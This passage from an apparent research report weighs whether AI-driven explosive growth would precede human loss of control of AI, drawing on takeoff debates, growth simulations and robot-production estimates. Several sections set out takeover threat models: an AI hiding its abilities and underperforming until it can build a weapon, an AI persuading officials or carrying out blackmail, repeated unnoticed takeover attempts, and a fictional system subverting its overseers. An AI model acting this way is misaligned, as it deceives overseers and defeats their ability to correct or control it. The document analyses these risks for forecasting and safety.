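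People might also use AI to do harm deliberately. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse first among very bad outcomes, and notes that the safety policies of leading AI companies already consider dangers such as catastrophic cyberattacks. Its list includes disasters that would radically worsen the future of a single country, so many of them would not be existential catastrophes.

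In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep their best AI off the market. That would explain low growth but not a loss of control, so this scenario has to be combined with another. It also requires governments to control most of the world's best AI research and to give up the profits from selling it.

Finally, destroying the world might be easier than making it grow faster. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth. "Dozens" looks too high, since nine countries have nuclear weapons and even a full-scale nuclear war might leave enough survivors to recover. Actors able to cause a catastrophe may also not do so for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other's cities by the 1960s, but no nuclear war has happened since. An early catastrophe would need an accident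 or someone who wants it. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system might have reasons to cause one that most people don't, such as carrying out a blackmail threat, or might be able to survive the disaster and rebuild.

### When AI is still too expensive to transform the economy

New AI abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run, and the price falls later. AI can speed up the whole economy only if it does many people's jobs for less than those people cost, but a single copy might be enough to influence a government. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs a million dollars a day and controls a political faction from behind the scenes. That is $365 million a year, which is far too expensive for replacing office workers but affordable for a government or a large company.

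One of his scenarios combines these points. A government requisitions a country's largest computing centers and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The system is worse than people at handling objects, but better at science and at predicting human behavior. It persuades the authorities that their safeguards are sufficient, and people soon pass the point of no return. The economy changes slowly, because the AI is so expensive and still has to get around restrictions. World output therefore doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, although people lost control near the beginning.

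The length of such a period would depend on how fast the price of AI falls. If a professional costs $100 an hour, and AI that does the same work starts at $10,000 an hour and halves in price every six months, AI would take a little over three years to match the professional's price, which is long enough for an election or a short war. The period could be shorter, because the chips that train a system can also run it, and a company with enough of them could have many copies working as soon as training ended. A system that existed in only a few copies would also be easier to monitor.

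There could be warning signs even if growth stays slow until control is lost. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies invent robots and self-driving cars years before AI becomes dangerous, but these spread so slowly that people lose control of AI first. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. By that time, people have seen several smaller AI failures, weaker systems have made large profits, and almost everyone is alarmed. Kokotajlo would judge how slow a takeoff is by conditions before the point of no return: whether there are early failures to learn from, whether the AI systems differ from one another, whether people understand the risk, whether many projects are competing, and how strange the world has become.

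### Breaking a single link

Jones also expects some of AI's harms to come before most of its economic benefits, but for a different reason. Weak links hold back growth, so large economic gains require AI to take over nearly every task. The same weak links may speed up the risks, because damaging just one can do great harm. For example, someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The blog Future Economist adds that harm can start when companies have deployed AI in only a small part of the economy.

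In a simple model, a process has ten tasks, and AI learns each one at a random time in the next ten years, with every date equally likely and independent of the others. The expected wait for the *k*th task to be learned is 10*k*/11 years, so on average AI learns the first after about 0.9 years and the last after about 9.1. If any one ability is enough to do great harm, but the large economic gains need all ten, the danger arrives on average about eight years before the gains.

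This result depends heavily on the words "any one". An attacker who needs a particular ability has to wait for that one, however many others AI has already learned:

| Abilities an attacker needs | Expected wait if any will do | Expected wait if only particular ones will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 4.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 9.1 years | 9.1 years |

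With three particular abilities, the gap between danger and benefit shrinks from about eight years to a year and a half.

Taking control is also harder than breaking something. A crash of the financial system would be terrible, but people would still be in charge afterwards. A takeover requires many steps to succeed while people try to stop them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces the causal pathways from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophic AI risk, including sudden and gradual loss of control. Defenders can try to interrupt these pathways at any point. If a takeover had ten independent steps and each succeeded 90% of the time, the whole attempt would succeed only 35% of the time, or 11% if each step succeeded 80% of the time.

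But an attacker may get more than one attempt. With an 11% chance each time, ten attempts would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. The failures would have to go unnoticed, because a failed takeover that people recognized would be the clearest warning they could get. Persuading officials to do nothing is more worrying here, because it takes fewer steps and a failed attempt looks like an ordinary bad argument.

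Weak links also allow AI to become very capable while growth stays modest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives Jones's current estimate of the gain from automating all cognitive labor as 19% of GDP. Spread over ten years, that gain would add less than two percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 3% to about 5%. Yet an AI that could replace all cognitive labor could presumably plan, persuade, write software and do research, which are most of the abilities Kokotajlo's routes require. The calculation leaves out the discoveries that so many automated researchers would make, so growth could be much faster than 5%. Even so, people could plausibly lose control before growth reached 30%, because growth that fast probably requires robots to do most physical work as well.

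In his February 2026 slides, Jones argues that if the transformation takes 30 years instead of five, people should use the extra time to prepare. He says that spending a third of 1% of US GDP on AI safety, about $100 billion, would be easy to justify. But the slow spread of the benefits gives people time only if the dangers also develop slowly, and his point about breaking a single link is a reason to expect some to develop quickly.

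### The case that growth comes first

Christiano's argument starts from how engineers usually develop technology. Before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. In passages that Yudkowsky answered in their 2021 exchange, Christiano supposes that a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that transformed the world without being able to take it over, because the profits over those six months would be enormous.

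The same reasoning applies to weapons. If an AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, someone else could have spent less on an earlier AI that gave a fairly large advantage, and used it to stop the owner. A would-be conqueror would then face opponents with AI nearly as good as its own, rather than opponents with none.

Competition makes it harder for one project to get far ahead. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and expected that to grow into the trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He thinks big jumps happen in areas that have had little investment. For example, individual programmers had worked on Go before Google DeepMind built AlphaGo with a large team and far more computing power. An industry that had already spent trillions would have found most of the easy improvements, and competitors would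 soon copy any new one.

Christiano also expects AI to take over its own research gradually. At some point, AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. When AI overtook human researchers, it would be improving the technology about as fast as they were, so he would expect its impact to double in about a year, not a few weeks. A jump could still happen if people refused to use AI for research for a long time and then changed their minds.

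This need not involve the whole economy. Christiano put Google at about 1% of the US economy and imagined that it and its peers could reach 10–20%. If AI companies went from 1% of an economy to 15% in five years, while everything else grew by 3% a year, the economy as a whole would grow by about 6% a year, double the usual rate. Everyone would notice that growth, though it is far from explosive.

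Another reason to expect growth first, which Kokotajlo lists as an objection to his own view, is that AI may have several ways to cause a point of no return but has many more ways to be useful. A coding assistant, a translation system and a warehouse robot can all make money without being good at politics or war. If abilities arrived in random order, some useful ones would very probably arrive before all the abilities needed for a takeover.

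### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argues that a technology can closely resemble a later one without having nearly the same effect. He points out that nobody made a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes didn't fly 80% as well as their successful plane. He thinks the history of AI will always look gradual to someone who searches it for early versions, but those versions may have had very little effect.

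Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. If each leads to 1.001, only 0.2% more, the number has risen by about the same factor. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's answer that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. The chain reaction is a good comparison for AI working alone. But while people still do much of the research, progress continues even if AI can't yet sustain a chain reaction of its own, and AI adds to that progress.

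Yudkowsky's favorite example of a jump is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees can't build spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both went unused for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, look for anything that makes their products more useful. Yudkowsky answers that human brains still prove that a small design change can produce very general intelligence. He's right that this is possible, but the example doesn't show that AI developers, who are working hard to find such a change, would find one suddenly.

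Yudkowsky also argues that regulation would keep useful AI from showing up in growth statistics. He says companies can already design a vaccine in a day, and regulators take up most of the remaining time. He expects the company that ends the world to have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have needed a few more years to approve. Christiano replies that AI could improve many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thinks it unlikely that all would. That seems right over a decade or two, but if the dangerous system appears two years after the useful one, even an eager country would have trouble building the factories in time.

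A dangerous AI might also have reasons to look less capable than it is. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, because people would notice the other 5%, while a system able to hide everything could act. A small improvement in its ability to hide would therefore change its behavior completely. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to pretend to be weaker for the year it takes to reach 800. During that year it would contribute less to growth than it could, and economists would see nothing unusual in the growth data.

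Finally, Yudkowsky expects the dangerous system to be an odd prototype outside the main area of investment. Somebody might spend $1 billion on the right idea before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if the AI industry was spending trillions on other ideas. Christiano replies that if such prototypes could end the world, similar ones should sometimes suddenly create products worth $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky again answers that regulation would hold the products back. That's a weak answer for software, which companies can often sell without anyone's approval, and he concedes that coding tools are relatively unregulated.

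Yudkowsky describes a world in which AI persuades voters to open borders and allow more housing, so that output doubles in four years and real artificial general intelligence comes only afterwards. He thinks everyone would still die. Christiano's argument, even if correct, is about how much warning people would get, and they would still have to act on it.

### Automating 30% of tasks

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to answer the point that AI can be useful in many ways. In his model, AI has to take over an unusually large share of the tasks that people do, say 30%, to speed up world growth. He thinks that by then it may well have taken over enough tasks to make at least one point of no return possible.

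Whether this works depends on how many abilities each route requires. Suppose AI learns tasks in random order and has learned 30% of them. If a route to loss of control needs *n* particular abilities, the chance that AI has them all is about 0.3ⁿ. With seven independent routes, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − 0.3ⁿ)⁷:

| Abilities each route needs | Chance that a given route is open | Chance that at least one of seven is open |
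|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 92% |
| 2 | 9% | 48% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.7% |

So Kokotajlo's reply is convincing if a takeover needs only one or two abilities, and weak if it needs five. Having several possible routes to a takeover strengthens his reply, but not as much as needing fewer abilities for each route.

AI doesn't learn tasks in random order, however. It can already write and program, but it can't yet fix a pipe. If loss of control mainly requires persuasion, planning, hacking and research, AI will probably learn the relevant abilities among the first 30%, and the table understates the danger. If it also requires armies, factories or laboratories that AI can run by itself, the lack of physical skills would delay both loss of control and growth.

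How quickly AI reaches 30% matters more than the figure itself. By the estimate described earlier, machines took over nearly half of all tasks in US private business between 1950 and 2023, and growth didn't speed up. The same change over five years might speed it up a great deal. Whether and when control is lost also depends on how long it takes anyone or anything to use an open route, and on what defenders do in the meantime.

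### Points of fact in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions about the world:

| Question | Answer that favors growth first | Answer that favors an early loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| How many abilities does it take to end human control? | Many, including physical ones | A few cognitive ones |
| How useful is AI just below the dangerous level? | Almost as useful as dangerous AI | Much less useful |
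| How soon does useful AI affect the economy? | Within months, at least in some countries | After years of approvals and construction |
| Do defenders have comparable AI that they can trust? | Yes, because rivals are close behind | No, because nobody can make it reliably safe |
| Does AI show people what it can do? | Yes, because developers test it and sell it | No, because it hides its abilities |

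The question about defenders probably matters most for safety rather than timing. In Christiano's picture, slightly weaker AI protects people from slightly stronger AI. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes everyone can make their most powerful systems do what they want. If they can't, more competitors with advanced AI means more systems that might escape, and a profitable industry makes the problem worse.

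Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn the disagreement into bets and mostly failed. Christiano guessed that Codex, then OpenAI's coding system, would start out worth less than $10 million a year and double in value annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead in two. Christiano also predicted that AI would speed up programming very significantly before any catastrophe. By February 2026, Jones could cite a Claude model that outscored any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. The result fits Christiano's view better because he had committed himself to the prediction, but Yudkowsky had also allowed that a "super Codex" might come first.

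The bet Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed that was closest to the question of which comes first was whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before the world ended. Christiano thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude rebounds from a pandemic. He said his view didn't rule out 10% growth, but that it would look much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. They never settled the terms, partly because Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. A year of 10% growth that clearly came from AI would be strong evidence for Christiano's view, while years of 3% growth are much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's, because both expect ordinary growth until AI is far more powerful.

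## Simulations and production estimates: how long fast growth would lag capable AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued largely from analogy about how soon useful AI would affect world output. Several groups have since tried to calculate the delay. Some simulate the whole economy, some only AI research, and others estimate how fast factories and robots could multiply. Their estimates range from no delay to most of a decade, partly because they measure the delay from different starting points.

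### GATE: fast growth before full automation

The research institute Epoch AI built GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) to simulate a feedback loop between AI and the economy. Investors pay for more chips, better chips and better algorithms. AI can then do more work and take over more kinds of tasks, which raises output and gives investors more to spend.

Potlogea and Ho report that, with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate roughly 50–70% of tasks. They had expected full automation to cause explosive growth, but were surprised that so much of the acceleration came so early.

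A simplified calculation shows how 30% could be enough. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. Suppose AI does 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts, people do the rest, and investment in everything else keeps up. Output could then rise, in total, to this many times its starting level:

| Elasticity | If people move to the remaining tasks | If people stay where they are |
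|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

Growth would average 20% a year if the 2.5-fold rise took five years, but less than 5% if it took 20. So the 30% threshold implies fast growth only if AI takes over those tasks within a few years.

In GATE, that speed comes from enormous investment. The simulation's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, which seemed huge at the time, committed $500 billion. The reasoning is that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and whoever automated all their work could capture much of that. Even a vast investment would therefore pay off if it brought full automation sooner.

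Actual investment was far below $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons, such as fear of regulation, doubts about robots, and the small share of AI's benefits that AI companies keep, but they can't identify the main one. They treat the shortfall as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good evidence that the simulation's timeline is too fast. The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

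The simulation can include three optional assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors aren't sure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and people who lose a task to AI can't move to another. With all three, growth is 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the last century, when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Growth becomes explosive only around the point where AI can do every task.

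Even this version leaves out both the robots that manual work requires and the time companies take to adopt AI, which are the two most obvious causes of a deployment lag. GATE therefore can't show how long the lag would be. Its design also almost rules out the scenario Kokotajlo worries about, in which AI advances rapidly while output stays on trend. Potlogea and Ho explain that GATE can produce a software intelligence explosion only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, above 1,000% a year.

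The GATE paper's conclusion is more modest than its simulation results. The paper finds it hard to justify near-certainty either way about explosive growth, and it presents the model as a source of qualitative lessons rather than dates.

A more recent model, from a working paper for the Anthropic Institute by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), includes some friction because displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations while AI automates cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, yet GDP growth reaches only 15% a year, half the explosive threshold. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The difference between the scenarios reflects how capable AI becomes more than any estimate of delay.

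### The AI Futures Model: dates for AI ability

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI research instead of the economy. Kokotajlo leads the group, which forecasts four main milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world, if those people had to work without AI.
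- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a three-number version of the model that gives similar dates. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That points to spring 2028.

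The starting value is the weak point because nobody has measured it well. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up by April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. The evaluation organization METR had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true starting value were 1.04, the same calculation would give 44 months and a date in 2030.

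The group has also written two detailed scenarios. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year. During that year, a system called Agent-4 begins quietly subverting its overseers. The chapter on how AI transforms the economy is set later, in 2028.

The second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes to a podcast episode about the plan, GDP grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries cap growth to stop it going higher.

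These are the dates the group has given, with output growth where it has given any:

| Forecast or scenario | Coding or research milestone | Superintelligence | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Full coding automation in 2027 | End of 2027 | No rate given; the economy changes in 2028 |
| *AI 2027* at 65% of its pace | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | None given |
| Update of April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | | None given |
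| Update of November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | | None given |
| *AI 2040*, if governments do nothing | | 2030 | None given |
| *AI 2040*, if they follow the plan | | 2040 | About 85% a year by 2032–33 |

The second row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

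The forecasts moved later, then earlier. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because of better results from coding agents (Kokotajlo 2026). METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

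The forecast date has moved by years within twelve months, which is a reason to be wary of it, but the interval between milestones has been steadier. Superintelligence follows full coding automation by about one year in the original scenario and about a year and a half at the slower pace. A later change to the model lengthened the interval somewhat, because developers have to train a new system before they can benefit from better research methods.

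The model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and chip production, an effect that could shorten the longest takeoffs. It also doesn't simulate world output, but it does relate AI ability to the revenue of the leading AI company. In August, the group's median estimate was that this revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. A company that started with $50 billion in annual revenue and grew sixfold a year would reach $1.8 trillion after two years, still less than 2% of world output. So the company could be close to automating its own research while the economy as a whole looked almost normal.

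Davidson's 2023 compute-based model was an early attempt to simulate AI research and the economy together. It started from the computing power needed to train AI that could do a given share of tasks, then simulated how that AI would speed up both research and output. GATE has since developed the economic side of this approach, and the AI Futures Model the research side. This split is unfortunate here, because estimating how long fast growth would lag capable AI requires both.

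### Why factories would start later than software

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, argues that an industrial explosion would start after an intelligence explosion and be slower at first.

Fast growth would begin later than capable AI because physical work is harder to automate than AI research. AI research is a fairly narrow set of tasks, all done on computers, and people leave behind documents and recordings that AI can learn from. Physical work is much more varied, and data about it are expensive to collect.

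Growth through robots would be slower than progress in AI software because robot technology improves more slowly and each round of production takes longer. The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes between one and four years to double. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it finishes training it, but building the first few million humanoid robots would take years even if an engineer perfected the design tomorrow.

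The essay divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A warehouse worker might wear a camera and an earpiece and get advice on each step, while AI reorganizes the warehouse and schedules deliveries. In the second, robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, atomic-scale machines build things, and production could double in days or weeks. Forethought bases that estimate on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

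For this report's question, the first stage matters most, because it needs no new robots. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| Workers as productive as the best today | 2 times |
| Firms as well run as the best today | 3 times |
| Office workers who move to manual jobs | 2 times |
| All together | about 10 times |

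A summary of *The Industrial Explosion* gives the time as "within a few years". If it took five years, growth would average almost 60% a year, and explosive growth would begin soon after AI mastered cognitive work.

That looks too optimistic. The best firms are probably the best partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. More importantly, all three are gains in labor, and a tenfold increase in effective labor doesn't bring ten times as many machines, trucks and power stations. In the standard model with labor earning 60% of income, a tenfold increase in labor alone raises output about fourfold. That would mean growth of 32% a year if it took five years, but 15% if it took ten, and AI direction might easily take ten years to spread through farms and building sites. Forethought accepts that the pace would depend on regulation and how well people adapted, and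 it labels the essay a rough research note.

For the second stage, the essay estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One method for making the estimate starts from US manufacturing, which uses a little over two dollars of buildings and equipment for each dollar of value it adds in a year. At that rate, factories devoted to making more factories would need about two years to build their equivalent. Running them day and night under expert AI management might halve that time.

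Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper to make. In other industries, production typically has to double several times before costs halve. If robots took three doublings, and halving their cost doubled their growth rate, then the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Mathematically, this series ends in a singularity, with infinite output in a finite time. Ord's argument about generation times implies that the time needed to build each new generation of factories would prevent this.

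### A two-sector economy that copies itself

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses much more detailed data to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A made-up economy with two industries shows the method.

One industry makes materials and the other makes machines, including the robots that do all the work. Making one unit a year takes:

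| Product | Materials used up | Machines in place |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of materials | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| One machine | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A tenth of all machines wear out each year. Everything an industry makes has to go somewhere:

output = inputs used up + replacements + new capital + consumption.

Suppose that nobody consumes anything and the economy makes 100 machines a year.

1. The machine industry uses 40 units of materials. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to make 50 units to have 40 left over.
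2. Making 50 units of materials takes 75 machines, and making 100 machines takes another 50. The economy therefore has 125 machines in place.
3. Of the 100 new machines, 12.5 replace those that wear out. The other 87.5 add to the stock, which grows by 87.5/125, or 70% a year.

With continuous compounding, output doubles in ln 2/0.7 years, which is almost exactly one year.

If people kept half of the 87.5 extra machines for their own consumption, as cars for example, growth would fall to 35% and doubling would take two years. Growth would also drop, from 70% to about 52%, if each machine took half a year to install, because the economy would have to build for the larger stock it would have six months later.

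The 70% rate also depends on making the right mix of products, two machines for each unit of materials. With hundreds of industries, the mix is too hard to guess, so a computer solves for it and the growth rate together. John von Neumann worked out how to do this in the 1930s. The fastest possible rate is an eigenvalue, a number that describes how much a set of linear equations scales its inputs.

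Binder applied the method to about 400 US industries as they operated in 2017, with robots and computers in place of workers. The table adds one obstacle at a time and assumes that factories run around the clock, apart from maintenance:

| Obstacle added | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None; labor is free | 0.85 a year | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing power cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
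| Mining and energy get more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Growth in the last row is still about 38% a year. If factories kept their present hours, it would be 26%, slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

None of this assumes any invention beyond the AI and robots. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the doubling time falls to between four and eight months when producers can change their methods, for example by using cheaper buildings that don't last as long.

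Most inputs affect the result less than one might expect, but the price of robots and computing power matters. According to Binder's August 2026 article, a tenfold increase in that price has no significant effect, though in the longer series it cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from eleven months to eighteen.

### The first doubling is the slow one

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for the fastest growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and metals would have to rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Until that shift happens, the economy can't make enough of the goods used to produce other goods.

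The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* simulates the shift. A planner decides where to invest, on the condition that nobody's living standards fall. The measure of success is energy output, since every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to build. Counting in years from full automation:

| Conditions | Energy output doubles | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Factories keep today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 |
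| Factories run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| The same, with a half-year construction lag and half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 |

In the last row, energy output grows by about 17% a year on average during the first doubling and 35% during the second. If energy is a fair guide to total output, growth therefore becomes explosive roughly four years after full automation. Binder doesn't convert the results into GDP because prices would change too much for the figure to be meaningful.

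The process could continue with far less investment. In a simpler version, investors put part of GDP into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after about five years if they put in 13% of GDP, and after about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. Restricting robots would therefore delay a country's explosive growth less than one might hope, provided a few investors could still build them somewhere.

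In the simulation, machinery and metal production double within months. Together they make up less than 2% of output, so doubling both would barely change the growth rate of the economy. An industrial explosion would therefore be visible in machine tool orders well before it was visible in gross world product.

Several objections concern what happens before the period these estimates cover. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, since Binder assumes the robots already work. Binder replies to worries about slow adoption that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the date of explosive growth, but wrong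 for predicting whether it would come before loss of control. A later arrival of AI would delay both, while a few extra years of adoption would delay only growth.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised two further doubts. One suspected that advanced chips would slow growth because their supply chain is so complicated. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy would need, but admitted not having examined them in detail. The other reader asked who would buy all the output if people stay in control and want only so many cars. Binder's August article answers this well for the first few doublings, since giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth at full speed would need some other motive, such as an arms race.

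Binder also doubts that a few bottlenecks would prevent the first doublings of production, which fits the earlier calculation with 1% of tasks left to people. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, provided that everyone else could learn that task and lived near enough to do it.

### How many robots the world could build

Binder's clock starts when robots can do everything, and the world makes very few of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated production for 2025 and the recent trend:

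| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest but the least reliable. It is based on very few robots, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

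Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand practically unlimited. Building a factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so companies would spend much of 2028 on construction. Most parts are plentiful, but precision reducers, the sets of gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb, are scarce. The world makes about 3 million a year of one important type, and each humanoid needs six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expand.

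By one estimate, the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures assume human engineers and managers throughout, and exclude the effect of robots helping to build more robots.

Even if the world made 10 million robots in a year, and each worked around the clock and replaced four people, they would add the equivalent of 40 million workers, a little over 1% of the world's workforce. That would not make world output grow by 30%. Binder's simulation needs fewer robots than this comparison suggests, because its fastest-growing economy uses them in construction, metalworking and assembly, where they add to production capacity. Even in that economy, the number of robots reaches about 20 million only in the fourth year.

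### Comparing the gaps

| Estimate | Delay between capable AI and explosive growth | What changes it most |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, from Potlogea and Ho | None; growth explodes when AI can do 50–70% of tasks, or near 100% with the added brakes | How much people invest, and whether they use AI at once |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence comes first, and the economy changes the next year | How strongly AI speeds up AI research |
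| *AI 2040* | Growth comes first, seven or eight years before superintelligence | Whether governments hold superintelligence back |
| First stage, from Forethought | A few years of very fast growth, starting soon after AI masters cognitive work | Whether machines and energy can keep up with better labor |
| Transition, from *The AI Industrial Explosion* | About four years after full automation, plus the wait for capable robots | When robots can do all physical work, then factory hours and construction lags |
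| Robot supply, from Denain and Rivière | Probably more than three years after robots become capable | How fast suppliers can expand, especially for reducers |

The estimates disagree less than the table suggests. GATE has almost no delay because it leaves out adoption and robots. The production estimates include both, and each gives a delay of several years. The estimates do conflict over the first stage, when AI directs human workers. If Forethought is right about that stage, growth could speed up sharply before many robots exist. It seems likelier that machines and energy would hold growth back, in which case the economy would take years to reach 30% growth after AI can do nearly all cognitive work.

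None of these models contains a tested account of when people would lose control of AI. GATE has no variable for it, and the AI Futures Model forecasts what AI will be able to do, not whether anyone can contain it. In *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, the group chose whether people lose control, so the stories are useful for thinking through a mechanism but aren't evidence of how often it would happen. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's own judgment, which is not a model output, is that the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15% even with the *AI 2040* plan in place.

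The production estimates indicate how long people would have to keep control of AI for explosive growth to come first. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and robots can do nearly all physical work two years later, which is an optimistic guess. Adding Binder's production estimate of four years puts explosive growth around the end of 2033. People would then have to stay in control of increasingly superhuman AI for six years, or nine if the robots took five years instead of two.

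Forethought notes that a slower industrial explosion would also delay any takeover that depended on new physical infrastructure. The length of the delay depends on how many machines the takeover would require. In Binder's round-the-clock simulation, energy output has nearly quadrupled by the time there are 20 million robots, so a takeover that needed that many would come after growth had exploded. A takeover that needed a hundred thousand robots could come years earlier, and one that needed only persuasion and hacking could happen before any new factories were built.

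## Historical evidence: conquest, industrialization and slow-spreading technology

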